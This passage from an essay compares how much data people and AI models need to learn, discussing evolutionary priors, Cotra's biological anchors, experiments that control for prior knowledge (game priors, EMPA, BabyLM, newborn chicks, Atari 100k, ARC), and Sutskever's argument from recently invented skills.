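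### Learners who cannot see or hear

Patel doesn't think the exact figure matters, because people who are blind or deaf have the same general intelligence as everyone else. Byrnes made a similar objection in his replies to Knoche. He recalled, without checking, that vision supplies more than 99% of the data that the senses send to the brain. If so, a child born blind receives less than 2.4 × 10^13 bits by the age of twelve, about a seventh of what is in the model's text, and still learns to talk, reason and read Braille. (Knoche thinks the other senses together might supply about as much as vision, in which case the blind child loses only half.)

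This is strong evidence that the volume of visual data isn't what makes people learn quickly, but weaker evidence that the senses don't matter, because children can learn many of the same facts through different senses. A child can discover that a cup is solid, hollow and smaller than a bucket by looking at it or by handling it. Losing sight therefore removes most of the bits a child receives but a much smaller share of what the child can learn. A blind child can also still choose which objects to handle.

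People who are both deaf and blind would be a harder test. Helen Keller, the most famous example, lost her sight and hearing at nineteen months, so she had already seen and heard a good deal. Many people born deafblind have other disabilities with the same cause, which makes it difficult to tell how much sensory data an otherwise typical brain could do without.

Patel adds that deaf people who rely on signing and reading take in far less than 200 million words. But signs are language too, and signers can tell a story about as quickly as speakers, so a deaf child of signing parents may not be short of language. Deaf children who have no language they can perceive in their first years often have lasting difficulty with grammar. People can manage with much less language than average, but apparently not if they get almost none in those early years.

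Byrnes also pointed out that the second row of the table counts what the person sees but no images for the model. Many models do learn from images. Meta's figure of about 40 trillion tokens for Llama 4 Scout, an open model from 2025, covers pictures as well as text. The eyes move to a new point about three times a second, so a twelve-year-old has had around 600 million glances. LAION-5B, a public collection from 2022, lists 5.85 billion captioned images, nearly ten times as many. The child's glances are connected, so they also show events unfolding, such as a cup falling when somebody pushes it off the table. But if we count separate pictures instead of bits from the retina, the model may have more visual data too.

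### Two ways to add evolution

The genome can hold at most 6.4 billion bits, eight times the 800 million bits in a person's words. Including all of it reduces the ratio of model data to human data from 200,000 to about 22,000. Including only the tenth or so that natural selection has conserved reduces it to about 110,000. If we measure evolution's contribution by the information it passes on, it accounts for at most one of the more than five orders of magnitude in the words-only gap.

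Someone who thinks of evolution as experience would want to count what our ancestors lived through. If a single line of ancestors had seen the world at a modern human retina's 12 million bits a second, without sleeping, for 500 million years, it would have taken in about 2 × 10^23 bits, over a billion times as much as the model's text contains. This illustrates an upper bound for the sight of one line and is not an estimate, because our ancestors of 500 million years ago had very simple eyes at best, and later ones slept. The figure would be larger if it included all the relatives whose deaths were part of natural selection.

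The genome could have kept at most one bit in every 30 trillion of this. The last row of the table therefore describes what it took to produce a newborn, not anything the newborn can use.

We should count pretraining the same way we count evolution, so if we count only the information that evolution left in the genome, we should count only the information that pretraining left in the weights. In 2025 John Morris and colleagues estimated that GPT-type language models can memorise about 3.6 bits per weight. At that rate, the 1.6 trillion weights of DeepSeek's larger model could hold about 5.8 × 10^12 bits, less than 4% of the information in 40 trillion tokens. The model's lead over the human then drops to a factor of about 800.

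If we instead count all the experience that went into human evolution, we should also count every token of the model's pretraining. Arguably, we should include the data used to train the networks that engineers discarded. Even if that made the model's total a thousand times larger, the person's total would still be much larger.

The figure of 22,000 breaks this rule because it counts only what evolution kept but everything that went into pretraining. This makes the model look more wasteful than either consistent count does. The opposite mixture, which counts all of the ancestors' experience but only the model's weights, would give the person some 30 billion times as much data as the model. Claims that evolution closes the data gap, or barely narrows it, may rely on one of these mixtures.

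The consistent figure of 800 mostly compares how much information two starting states can hold. It doesn't show that a person learns 800 times as efficiently, because the number of inherited bits is a poor guide to how much less data a learner needs.

### Twenty hours of driving, or sixteen years

The same choices arise for driving. Patel says a teenager can learn to drive with about 20 hours of practice. Even when he counts the teenager's previous sixteen years of life, he estimates that the total is at least three or four orders of magnitude less data than Waymo and Tesla have needed for their self-driving cars.

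Waymo's cars have driven about 200 million miles on public roads without a human driver, and Tesla's customers have supervised its driving software for about 10 billion miles. If the cars averaged 25 miles an hour, which is a guess, they drove for 8 million hours at Waymo and 400 million at Tesla. Waymo's total is 400,000 times the teenager's 20 hours, and Tesla's is 20 million times.

A sixteen-year-old who has been awake sixteen hours a day has had about 93,000 waking hours. If all of them count, Waymo's lead shrinks to a factor of 86 and Tesla's to about 4,300. If only real driving counts for the companies, Patel's three or four orders of magnitude therefore fit Tesla's fleet but not Waymo's. Waymo also trains its software on billions of simulated miles, and counting five billion of those would raise its factor from 86 to over 2,000. But if simulated miles count for Waymo, perhaps the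 time a teenager spends imagining driving should count too.

Fleet mileage is also a poor measure of training data. Tesla collects only selected clips from its customers' cars, and long stretches of empty motorway add little new information. The sixteen years are a poor measure too, since a teenager has spent much of that time indoors, reading or watching television. A few thousand hours as a pedestrian, cyclist and passenger may be more relevant to driving than all the rest.

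Adding evolution reverses the result here as well. Five hundred million years is about 4.4 × 10^12 hours, or 11,000 times the hours Tesla's fleet has driven. Our ancestors never saw traffic lights, but they had to judge how fast things were approaching, and those who were bad at it left fewer descendants.

These ratios also assume that the learners end up driving equally well, but newly licensed teenagers crash much more often per mile than experienced adults. Waymo reports that its cars have far fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers. A company that wanted only to match a newly licensed teenager might need much less data, but nobody has published how much less.

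### The same question in computation

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at the foundation Open Philanthropy, tried to measure evolution and childhood in computation instead of data. She wanted to forecast when somebody could afford to train a "transformative" model, one whose copies would together change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Her draft report used "biological anchors", guesses at the computation required, based on living things. She measured computation in FLOP, and one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation.

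Her lifetime anchor starts the count at birth and assumes that training the model will take about as much computation as a brain performs by the age of 32. According to a summary by the research organisation Epoch AI, the estimate based on biological numbers is about 10^27 FLOP. Cotra considered this far too low, partly because human technology is usually less efficient than nature. The estimate also implied that a training run on the scale of AlphaStar, a program that played the video game StarCraft II, had a good chance of producing a transformative model, which hadn't happened. She settled on a median of about 10^28 FLOP and gave the anchor a weight of only 5%.

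The 10^27 figure may already include an allowance for inefficiency. Over 32 years, or about a billion seconds, it implies 10^18 operations a second. In a 2020 review for the same foundation, Joseph Carlsmith thought that 10^15 operations a second would more likely than not be enough to match the brain.

Such allowances are hard to justify. According to *Open Thread 422*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, Cotra estimated that the algorithms of 2020 were about 2.5 orders of magnitude (roughly 300 times) worse than the brain. She based this on comparisons such as those between dialysis machines and kidneys, and between solar panels and leaves. A commenter, David Schneider-Joseph, objected that most of these comparisons had little to do with machine-learning algorithms in 2020.

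The evolution anchor instead counts all the computation that nervous systems have performed since the first neurons. Cotra assumed that about 10^21 animals were alive at any time and that the average one computed about as much as a nematode, a tiny worm. The total is about 10^41 FLOP, or only about 10,000 operations per second per animal over the roughly 10^16 seconds that animals with neurons have existed. Because this total includes the whole population, not just one line of ancestors, it corresponds to the computation used by the entire evolutionary search. Cotra gave this anchor a weight of 10%.

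A third anchor roughly counts the information that evolution left in the genome. It assumes a model with about as many weights as the genome has bytes, adjusted by a process in which a single data point may take years to collect. Epoch AI gives this anchor a median of about 10^33 FLOP and again a weight of 10%. Counting what evolution left in the genome therefore adds about five orders of magnitude to the lifetime figure, while counting all the animals adds thirteen.

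Even 10^41 may be too low. Nuño Sempere argues in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report* (2022) that it counts only the computation done by neurons. Rerunning evolution on a computer would also require simulating enough of the animals' environment, including weather, food, predators and one another, for intelligence to be useful. Sempere thinks this could raise the estimate by many orders of magnitude, though he doesn't know how many. A defender of the anchor could reply that fairly simple games, played for a very long time, might be enough. Nobody has worked out how simple a world could be and still produce intelligent animals.

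In *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, Ahuja and Schmidt tried to estimate how much computation it would take to simulate the environment, but made little progress. They then calculated an upper bound from the total energy that the Earth has received from the Sun. That energy could have supported 6 × 10^40 FLOP at the efficiency of a human brain, or 2 × 10^40 FLOP at the efficiency of a human body, both slightly below Cotra's figure. These limits apply to computation by living things, so they don't answer Sempere's objection about the computation needed to simulate everything else.

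One limit of the analogy with language models is that evolution needed an environment in which to test each animal. Pretraining needs only text that already exists, so developers don't have to simulate the lives of the people who wrote it.

Most people who follow the subject now think Cotra's forecast of transformative AI around 2050 is too late. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (February 2026), the blogger Scott Alexander argues that the method held up surprisingly well and that the forecast was off because of one wrong estimate. Cotra expected better algorithms to make each unit of computation about 1.3 times as effective every year, but the real factor was about 3. Together with the growth in computing power, that made effective computation grow 10.7-fold a year instead of 3.6-fold. Alexander also reports that the choice of anchors hardly mattered. The highest and lowest roughly cancel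 out, and a forecast that uses only the size of the brain and a planning horizon of hours to days gives nearly the same date.

Other writers are more critical of the evolution anchor. Nearly all of the computation it counts took place in nematodes, and it's hard to see why worms outside our ancestry should affect how difficult it is to build a mind. One can defend including them when estimating how much computation a blind search would need, but engineers who don't search blindly have no reason to use that much.

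Alexander's figures allow a rough check on the lifetime anchor. He estimates that training GPT-3 in 2020 took about 10^23 FLOP. If effective computation grew 10.7-fold a year for five years, it would reach about 1.4 × 10^28, which is past Cotra's median for a lifetime. No model has yet changed the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. This is only weak evidence against the idea that a lifetime's computation is enough, because Cotra's range was wide and such effects take time to appear. The evolution anchor is still almost thirteen orders of magnitude away.

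## Experiments that control for prior knowledge

To find out how much a good start helps a learner, researchers change the start, or match the data learners receive, and then measure the learning. Counting bits or operations doesn't show this.

### Hiding what people already know

Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, tried to put people in the position of a program with no prior knowledge. They began with a small game in which a robot climbs ladders, past fire and an angry pink creature, to reach a princess, and they didn't tell players the goal. Forty people finished in just under a minute on average, using about 3,000 inputs. Another forty needed about 6,500 inputs to finish the same game with different pictures, in which nothing looked like a ladder or a princess. A reinforcement-learning program with an extra reward for curiosity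 needed about 4 million inputs for either version.

The main experiment used a larger game in which the player has to fetch a key and take it to a door. The researchers made several versions with the same layout and shortest solution, and 120 people played each one.

| What the players saw | Average minutes to finish | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| The original game | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Plain blocks instead of recognisable objects | 4.3 | 11.1 |
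| Misleading pictures, such as ice cream for spikes | 6.1 | 13.7 |
| Plain blocks hidden among decoy blocks | 7.7 | 20.2 |
| Empty space that looks like platforms and ladders | 4.7 | 10.7 |
| The same, with every platform and ladder looking different | 7.6 | 14.8 |
| All the visual cues hidden at once | 20 | 40 |

In the original game, nearly everyone fetched the key before going to the door. With plain blocks, only 42 of the 120 players reached the key first. When all the cues were hidden, players took about eleven times as long and wandered almost at random. So many gave up that the researchers raised the pay from $1 to $2.25. An average over those who finish leaves out the people who found the game hardest, so the real slowdown was probably larger.

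Not knowing what a key is for hurt players less than not knowing which patches of colour were objects, or being unable to assume that things that look alike behave alike. Dubey and colleagues point out that infants acquire this knowledge roughly in order of how much its loss hurt players. They treat objects as connected wholes by two months and group similar ones together by three to five months, but recognise individual objects quickly only at around eighteen months or later. This order doesn't show that evolution supplied the most useful parts, because a two-month-old has already had a lot of time to look around, and people have to learn about ladders. The experiment measures the combined benefit of everything an adult brings to the game from evolution, childhood and earlier video games.

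To check whether the altered games were simply harder to see, Dubey and colleagues gave the curiosity-driven program similar versions of the small game, because the large one was too hard for it. Hiding the meaning of objects, their existence or their uses made no significant difference to the program, but it took nearly twice as long when similar things no longer looked similar. The researchers attribute this to its convolutional network, which detects the same features everywhere in an image, so even a learner that was supposed to lack prior knowledge had a useful bias.

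Without the visual cues, people still needed far fewer inputs than the program. Their twenty minutes of play came to about 60,000 inputs, at 3,000 a minute, while the program needed 4 million for an easier game. The players still knew that things fall and that the left arrow moves a character left. Turning the game on its side or reversing the controls raised the finishing time from the original 1.8 minutes to about three. When the researchers combined hidden cues, reversed gravity and scrambled keys, they had great trouble finishing the game themselves, even after playing an earlier version hundreds of times. They did not test the combined version on other people, so nobody knows how much of the human advantage would have remained.

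Prior knowledge can also be a handicap. In another small game, the researchers hid rewards in apparently empty space. Thirty people went straight to the princess, which ended the game, while a program that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward as they did.

### Building the knowledge into a machine

In *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning*, Tsividis, Loula and colleagues (2021) gave a program some of the knowledge that Dubey's players could not use. The program, EMPA, has built-in assumptions about how games work. A game consists of objects that belong to classes, and each class has its own way of moving and perhaps a goal, such as chasing another class. Objects affect one another only when they touch, and the game ends when some class has no objects left.

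EMPA still has to learn which rules apply. With ten classes of object there are more than 3.6 × 10^37 possible games, so identifying the right one takes about 125 bits. EMPA gives all of these games the same prior probability and updates by Bayes's rule. Its bias is therefore almost entirely representational, in Gordon and desJardins's sense, because it comes from limits on which games EMPA can describe. For example, EMPA cannot represent a game in which objects push each other from a distance.

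The researchers recruited 300 people and had 20 of them play each of 90 games, in which every object appeared as a plain coloured block. They scored people and programs by

learning efficiency = (levels won ÷ levels in the game) × (levels won ÷ steps taken)

In a game called Bait, the player pushes boxes into holes to clear a path to a key. EMPA won all five levels in fewer than 1,000 steps, about as fast as the median person, for an efficiency of at least 1 × 5/1,000 = 0.005. DDQN, a deep reinforcement-learning program, took 250,000 steps to win two levels and never won the rest. Its efficiency at the second win was 0.4 × 2/250,000 = 0.0000032, more than 1,500 times lower than EMPA's.

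EMPA was within a factor of ten of human efficiency on 79 of the 90 games. DDQN was more than 100 times less efficient than people on 67 games and more than 10,000 times less efficient on 22. Rainbow, a later program that learns Atari games faster than DDQN, did no better on average.

Some of this difference comes from the choice of games. People usually finished within 1,000 actions, when DDQN and Rainbow were still pressing buttons at random by design. EMPA also had two advantages over people. It received a list of objects and their positions instead of an image, and all the games were written in the same description language that it uses for its hypotheses. Tsividis and colleagues say it remains an open question whether the approach would work in environments that match the program's assumptions less closely.

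EMPA doesn't learn with a neural network, so its speed is no evidence that a network with the same knowledge would be equally fast. It may still be relevant to deep learning, because ordinary Bayesian inference reached human speed once it had suitable hypotheses. This reduces the need to explain human speed by an undiscovered learning algorithm. Dubey's results fit this account, since people became slow when they lost familiar cues.

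That argument is sound but limited, because EMPA and DDQN differ in much more than prior knowledge. EMPA also updates differently, plans ahead, and deliberately brings together objects that it has never seen touch. When Tsividis and colleagues replaced this directed exploration with random exploration, EMPA failed to win many games, much as DDQN had, so knowing what games are made of wasn't enough without a good way to investigate them. We therefore can't tell from this comparison how much of a thousandfold difference is due to the prior.

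### Changing only the starting weights

A cleaner test keeps the network and its learning procedure the same and changes only the weights it starts from. *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks* (McCoy and Griffiths, 2023) did this with artificial languages. Each language is a set of strings that follow a rule, such as AB, ABAB, ABABAB and so on. McCoy and Griffiths defined a prior that makes languages with short descriptions more probable, and drew 25,000 languages from it.

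They then used meta-learning to put this prior into a network. For each language, they trained a temporary copy of the network on a few strings and tested it on others. They then adjusted the original network's starting weights so that the next copy would learn that language better. After 25,000 rounds, the starting weights suited the whole family of languages. The rules that generated all the training data fit into a 21-kilobyte file.

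The test used 56 languages that were new to the network. A network with ordinary random weights needed about ten times as many examples as a Bayesian program designed for such problems, while the network with the distilled prior came close to the Bayesian program. The two networks differed only in their starting weights, so those weights must account for nearly all of the tenfold reduction in examples. The distilled network was also much faster, taking at most two and a half minutes to learn a language, compared with between a minute and a week for the Bayesian program.

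McCoy and Griffiths also pretrained the network on the pooled strings from all 25,000 languages, which worked much less well than meta-learning. The data came from the same source, but ordinary pretraining rewarded the network for predicting those strings, whereas meta-learning rewarded it for learning a new language quickly. This complicates the comparison between a language model's pretraining and evolution, because selection can also favour organisms that learn quickly, as it did in Hinton and Nowlan's simulation.

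The advantage mostly disappeared on real English. The researchers trained both networks on 8.5 million words that parents had said to their children, and measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words the network chooses between. The distilled network scored 19.67 and the ordinary one 19.75. The difference was larger, 51.2 against 57.4, with a much smaller network and about 270,000 words. The distilled network was also better at long chains such as "the book on the chair in the room by the kitchen", which resemble the repeating patterns in the artificial languages. Those languages had at most ten symbols, while the English text had over 17,000 different words, so there was little reason to expect a tenfold saving to carry over.

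The small file and the few examples also leave out the data used in the outer loop to find the starting weights. Under the researchers' settings, each language supplied about 105 training strings on average, so the outer loop used about 2.6 million training strings, plus many more for testing.

*Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata* (Lee, Han et al., 2026) used early training data with even less connection to language. A cellular automaton is a grid of squares that all update at once, each based on its own state and its neighbours' states. Here the grid is 12 by 12, each square has ten possible states, and a small random network supplies the update rule. Every sequence has a new rule, so a model has to work out the rule from the earlier grids to predict the next one.

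The researchers trained models of 400 million to 3 billion weights on 164 million tokens of these grids before giving them any text. On web pages, mathematics and computer code, these models matched the performance of models without this training 1.3 to 1.6 times faster. The largest model's text came to 98 billion tokens, so a 1.6-fold gain would mean needing about 61 billion, including the grids. Starting with 1.6 billion tokens of ordinary text helped less than starting with a tenth as many tokens of grids.

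Most of the benefit was in the attention layers, which relate each token to earlier ones. Resetting those layers to random values did more damage than resetting any other part. A better spread of large and small weights had helped Shuvaev and colleagues' shuffled network, but it doesn't explain all of the benefit here, because Lee and colleagues did better with automata than with an initialisation that copied only simple statistics of trained weights.

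The automata resemble the waves that cross a mouse pup's retina before its eyes open. In both cases, a short set of instructions generates patterns that prepare a network for data it has not yet received. A genome would have room for such instructions. But a 1.6-fold gain is tiny beside a 165,000-fold data gap, and Lee and colleagues have not tested the method on models trained on trillions of tokens. On one set of web pages, the gain grew with model size, from 1.3-fold at 1.6 billion weights to 1.6-fold at 3 billion.

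### A child's share of words

The BabyLM Challenge, a yearly competition that began in 2023, narrows the data gap between models and children by limiting how much text the models train on. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge*, the report on the first round, starts from the fact that children can acquire a language from fewer than 100 million words. According to *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (2026), models in the main tracks train on fewer than 100 million words or fewer than 10 million, and compete mostly on tests of syntax.

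The first round attracted more than thirty entries, and the best beat leading large language models on some tests of grammar and understanding. Better training methods and going through the text many more times helped more than presenting the text in order from easy to hard, as a parent or a school might.

One widely used test checks which of two sentences, such as "the cats annoy Tim" and "the cats annoys Tim", a model assigns a higher probability. GPT-BERT, which won the 2024 BabyLM challenge after training on 100 million words, chose correctly about 86% of the time, compared with about 89% for an individual person. On a test of everyday knowledge about objects, people and places, it scored about 58%, where guessing scores 50%. A model can evidently learn a great deal of grammar from about as many words as a child hears. Most of DeepSeek's 33 trillion tokens must therefore contribute something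 else, which may include the everyday knowledge that a child gets by living in the world.

*Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) says that the competition still aims to close the gap in data efficiency between people and machines. According to *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026), the rules now limit models to ten passes through the text but don't limit computation. The 2025 winner in one ranking of the 10-million-word track was a masked language model, which learns by filling in hidden words using the text on both sides. The choice of which words to hide changed during its training. Other strong entries combined this task with next-word prediction. These methods mostly help a model learn more from each sentence, so part of the gap seems to come from how developers normally train models and not from a lack of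 evolutionary priors.

A model trained on as many words as a child hears still learns under different conditions. Ten passes through 100 million words amount to a billion words of reading, whereas a child can't replay past conversations in full. The text also isn't much like what children hear. *BabyBabelLM* (2025) reports that only 39% of the text in the first round was developmentally plausible. This mismatch may not have mattered much, since a study it cites found that child-directed speech did not consistently improve grammatical learning in English, French or German.

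The competition also has its own outer loop, because dozens of teams try different designs on similar text and tests every year, and the next year's teams start from the winners. None of this counts towards the 100 million words. Another track lets a small model learn by interacting with a larger one, so, as with distillation, the small model may benefit from far more data than it reads. Children also get visual input. The competition has a track with pictures, but in 2024 no entry in it beat the organisers' own baselines.

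So far the main BabyLM tracks have used only English. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Gul, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) announced a track for English, Dutch and Chinese, which could show whether the winning methods suit language in general or just English.

### Chicks and models that see the same things

Justin Wood's laboratory controls everything newborn chicks see, which researchers may not do with children. *Modeling Object Recognition in Newborn Chicks using Deep Neural Networks* (2021) explains that this is possible because chicks can walk on their first day and don't need a parent. The laboratory hatches the eggs in darkness and puts each chick alone in a chamber where the only object is a virtual one on a screen. After a week of seeing this object from a limited range of angles, chicks can recognise it from new angles.

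The 2021 paper contrasts this with machine-learning systems that need thousands to millions of labelled images. The comparison makes the chick seem to need less data than it does, because a single object provides many examples. If a chick is awake for twelve hours a day and takes in ten views a second, it has about three million views in a week.

*Are Vision Transformers More Data Hungry Than Newborn Visual Systems?* (2023), also from Wood's laboratory, made the comparison fairer. The researchers built a copy of the chamber in a video-game engine, recorded what an animal moving around in it would see, and trained vision models on the recordings. The models started with random weights and got no labels during this training. Both kinds of model used time as a teaching signal. One was trained on the assumption that images a moment apart probably show the same thing. The models learned to recognise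 the object from new angles, as the chicks had, so on this task they did not need richer visual experience than a newborn animal.

The chicks and the models still differed. A chick shows what it has learned by walking towards the familiar object, whereas the researchers had to train a simple classifier on the models' output to find out what the models had learned. A chick also decides where to look, and it inherits a drive to stay close to the first conspicuous object it sees. Telling shapes apart is also a much easier problem than learning a language.

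Recognising an object may not require much inherited knowledge, but expecting it to continue existing when hidden seems to. *Object permanence in newborn chicks is robust against opposing evidence* (2024) describes two experiments with eight chicks each. The chicks' chambers contained no solid objects, and their food was loose grain because a heap of grain doesn't keep its shape. One group grew up in a virtual world where objects never passed behind anything. The other repeatedly saw an object disappear behind one screen and come out from behind another. When tested, both groups behaved as if a hidden object stays where it disappeared.

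Sixteen chicks is a small sample, but this is about as clear as evidence for an inherited bias gets. The chicks could not have learned the rule from their visual experience, because one group had no relevant evidence and the other had thousands of observations against it. It's hard to regard the bias as an ordinary prior, because even if each observation favoured the opposite rule by only two to one, a thousand of them would cancel out prior odds of 2^1000 to 1. The chick's expectation is probably wired so that this kind of experience doesn't change it, at least early in life. Such a bias saves the chick from having to learn the rule, but in a world where objects did jump about, no amount of data would correct it.

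### Two hours of Atari

In the usual comparison on Atari games, the person practises for about two hours and the program for weeks or years. The Atari 100k benchmark limits programs to 100,000 decisions per game, which is also about two hours of play. In 2024 Shengjie Wang and colleagues reported that, under this limit, their program EfficientZero V2 averaged about 243% of the human reference level over 26 games, with a median of about 129%.

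The program starts from random weights. As it plays, it learns to predict the results of its moves, and it uses these predictions to search through possible futures before it acts. It also learns again from old games, using its improved predictions. If we count only the time it spends playing the real game, it learns at least as quickly as the human tester in many of the games. The tester started with a human brain and several decades of experience, so the result is hard to reconcile with the view that today's learning algorithms are thousands of times worse than the brain's at everything.

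The imagined play might also count as data. People think ahead and relive old mistakes too, but they pay less attention to the world while doing so, so the imagining partly replaces their experience instead of multiplying it. This doesn't matter to an engineer with little data and plenty of computers, but someone who wants to know whether the program learns the way a brain does has more reason to count the imagined play.

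The averages should be read with caution. Each score is the program's lead over random play divided by the human lead over random play. In Breakout, random play scores about 2 and the human tester about 30, so a program that scores 400 is rated at about fourteen times the human level. A few such games can raise the mean a lot. The developers of an earlier program had also chosen the 26 games because existing methods could make progress on them.

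EfficientZero V2 did very badly where rewards are rare. In Private Eye, where a detective searches a city for clues and returns stolen goods, the human tester scored nearly 70,000 and the program about 100. A person who sees a detective in a city already has some idea of what to look for. Dubey and colleagues removed this kind of help for their players, in a game designed to resemble Montezuma's Revenge, another Atari game with few rewards. Prior knowledge is worth far more in such games, because the program has nothing to learn from until it happens to do the right thing. Where the score changes every few seconds, a good learning rule can make up for not knowing what things are.

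### Puzzles that assume very little

In 2019, Chollet published the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), which is meant to make the comparison fair through its choice of problems. Each puzzle shows two to four pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Chollet chose rules that need only basic ideas that young children have, such as that objects persist, that things can be counted, and that a shape can be reflected. Solvers who had read more would therefore not have the advantage they would have on a puzzle about capital cities.

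A learner that processes the puzzles as images still has an advantage. Hu, Cy and colleagues (2025) point out in *ARC Is a Vision Problem!* that most researchers had turned the grids into text, although rules like symmetry and gravity are visual. They placed each grid on a larger canvas and trained a small vision model with 18 million weights on ARC puzzles alone. The model solved 54.5% of the test puzzles, and a combination of models solved 60.4%, about the same as the average person's 60.2%.

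Much of the success came from biases that the researchers built in. A version that treated the grid as a single line of squares scored about 27%. Encoding positions in two dimensions helped, and so did training on grids at random places and sizes on the canvas, which teaches the model that moving or enlarging a picture doesn't change the rule. Together, these and similar changes added 27.7 percentage points, though none of them contains the answer to any puzzle. A person looking at the grids applies the same biases without thinking about them, so a model that reads the grids as text may fail because it lacks a sense of space rather than the ability to find a rule.

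The 400 public training puzzles supply too little data for the small model, so the researchers added about 1,000 artificial examples for each, roughly 400,000 in all. For every new test puzzle, they also trained the model further on the two to four examples provided, which they multiplied by rotating the grids and swapping colours. When they skipped the earlier training and used only this last step, the model still solved 26.4% of the puzzles, starting from random weights with good visual biases.

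By 2026 pretrained models could solve nearly all of the original puzzles. In July the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests, reported in *Claude Opus 5* that Anthropic's model had scored 97.5%, about the same as the best human result that Hu and colleagues list. Hu and colleagues' own models had reached only 11.1% on the harder second set.

The third version, ARC-AGI-3, consists of small games with no instructions, so a player has to explore even to learn the goal. People can solve all of them. The ARC Prize Foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* reported a score of 0.50% for the best AI model when the test came out in March 2026. In September, the foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that OpenAI's new model scored 62.7% with standard software around it and 99.9% with software that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's context. The higher score suggests that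 keeping track of what had already happened was a large part of the difficulty.

These models solve an unfamiliar puzzle after seeing a handful of examples, but they have already been pretrained. As with the model fine-tuned on 1,000 legal contracts, the result shows their data efficiency only from that starting point. Their developers may also have trained them on similar puzzles. Chollet wanted to separate that kind of help from learning, but the published scores don't show how much any such training contributed.

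When combined, the small vision models matched the average person on the original ARC puzzles without any training on text. Training on trillions of tokens therefore can't be the only way to get a good start on ARC.

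## Recent skills, later learning and brain size

ARC puzzles rely on ideas that young children already have, but algebra and computer programming are recent inventions. Sutskever takes their recency as a good reason to doubt that inherited priors explain why people learn so well.

### The argument from recent skills

In a conversation with Patel in November 2025, Sutskever first allowed that evolution may have given us "some unbelievable prior" for seeing and moving, since all our ancestors needed to do both well. He remembers that at five he could recognise cars well enough to drive, although a five-year-old spends most of the day at home and sees little variety. Robots can become dexterous after a huge amount of simulated practice, but learning a new skill in the real world as quickly as a person does seems far out of their reach.

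He doubts that the same is true of language, mathematics and programming. His argument goes roughly like this:

1. People can have a complicated inherited prior for a skill only if the skill was useful to their ancestors for a very long time.
2. Mathematics and programming are recent.
3. People nevertheless learn them quickly and reliably.
4. So people's advantage in learning them comes from a better general way of learning, not from a complicated prior.

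Premise 2 is easy to defend. Writing is about 5,000 years old, or 200 generations. At Kimura's rate of 0.29 bits per generation, selection could have added 58 bits to the genome in that time, and less than one bit in the three generations since people began programming computers. Kimura's rate may be too low, but most of our ancestors couldn't read anyway. As late as 1820, only about one adult in eight could. Language is a weaker example because people have been talking for at least tens of thousands of years. Sutskever puts more weight on mathematics and programming.

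Premise 3 has to be about learning rather than ability because, as Patel pointed out, models already do better than the average person at all three. Sutskever compares two students. One practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and becomes one of the best, while the other practises for 100 hours and also does very well. Most people would expect the second to have the better career, and Sutskever thinks models resemble the first.

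Still, people don't find mathematics easy. Children learn to talk without lessons, but plenty of adults struggle with fractions even after an hour of mathematics every school day for twelve years, or more than 2,000 hours. The psychologist David Geary calls abilities such as speech biologically primary, and calls abilities such as reading and algebra biologically secondary because most people need teaching to acquire them. If people relied only on a general way of learning, this large a difference between speech and algebra would be surprising. Practice explains part of it, since children hear speech all day, but inherited help with speech may explain another part.

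### Old brains and new skills

Suppose Sutskever is right about the general way of learning. Children don't invent it, so it must be largely inherited, and natural selection is the obvious explanation for its origin. It would then be an evolutionary prior in the broad sense, even though it contains nothing about mathematics.

Premise 1 also leaves out priors that evolved for one purpose and turned out to help with another. In 2007 the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Laurent Cohen proposed that reading and arithmetic reuse brain areas that evolved for older tasks, a process they call neuronal recycling. In people who can read, a patch on the underside of the left side of the brain responds strongly to written words. It is in nearly the same place in readers of English, Hebrew and Chinese, although no gene for reading could have put it there. Dehaene and Cohen suggest this is because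 that part of the visual cortex was already good at recognising small, detailed shapes.

Writing also seems to have adapted to the brain. Mark Changizi and colleagues reported in 2006 that the shapes strokes form where they meet, such as L and T, are common in the world's scripts if they are also common in natural scenes, where the edges of objects meet. Christiansen and Chater similarly argue that languages have adapted to children's brains. Programming languages have had less time to adapt, but people design them with other people in mind, which is why they have readable names and indented blocks.

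An inherited bias can also make a new skill harder to learn. A tiger is equally dangerous whichever way it faces, so it makes sense for an animal to treat a shape and its mirror image as the same thing. Young children often write letters backwards and confuse b with d. Dehaene attributes this to the inherited bias, which they have to overcome when they learn to read.

Neuronal recycling explains reading better than it explains programming. In 2020 Anna Ivanova and colleagues scanned people's brains as they read short computer programs. Reading code mainly activated a network that responds to many demanding tasks, rather than the brain's language areas. This gives Sutskever some support, because the network isn't specialised for one subject. But knowing where the brain processes code doesn't show how quickly people learn to program, or what they inherited that helps them.

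Education also helps people learn new skills quickly. A student who takes up programming at eighteen can already read, do algebra and follow instructions. This helps explain why a first programming course can be short, but not why the student has needed so little data overall, because the 200 million words already include school lessons. Teachers make those words more useful by choosing suitable problems and explaining mistakes, but models have a similar advantage because developers train them on textbooks and expert corrections.

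Sutskever's argument is therefore good evidence against inborn knowledge of mathematics or programming, but not against the idea that evolution is the source of fast learning. Besides a learning rule, evolution could have supplied broad expectations about objects and causes. Assumptions about objects, like those built into EMPA, may help a student think of a variable as a box with something in it.

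Sutskever seems to accept much of this. He says evolution may have given us "a small amount of the most useful information possible", which sounds more like a good learning rule than a large set of facts. He has ideas about the missing principle but won't discuss them publicly, so nobody else can test them. *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever’s November 2025 interview* (2025) calls this part speculation and notes that scientists still don't know which human abilities evolved and which are learned.

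### Learning after an education

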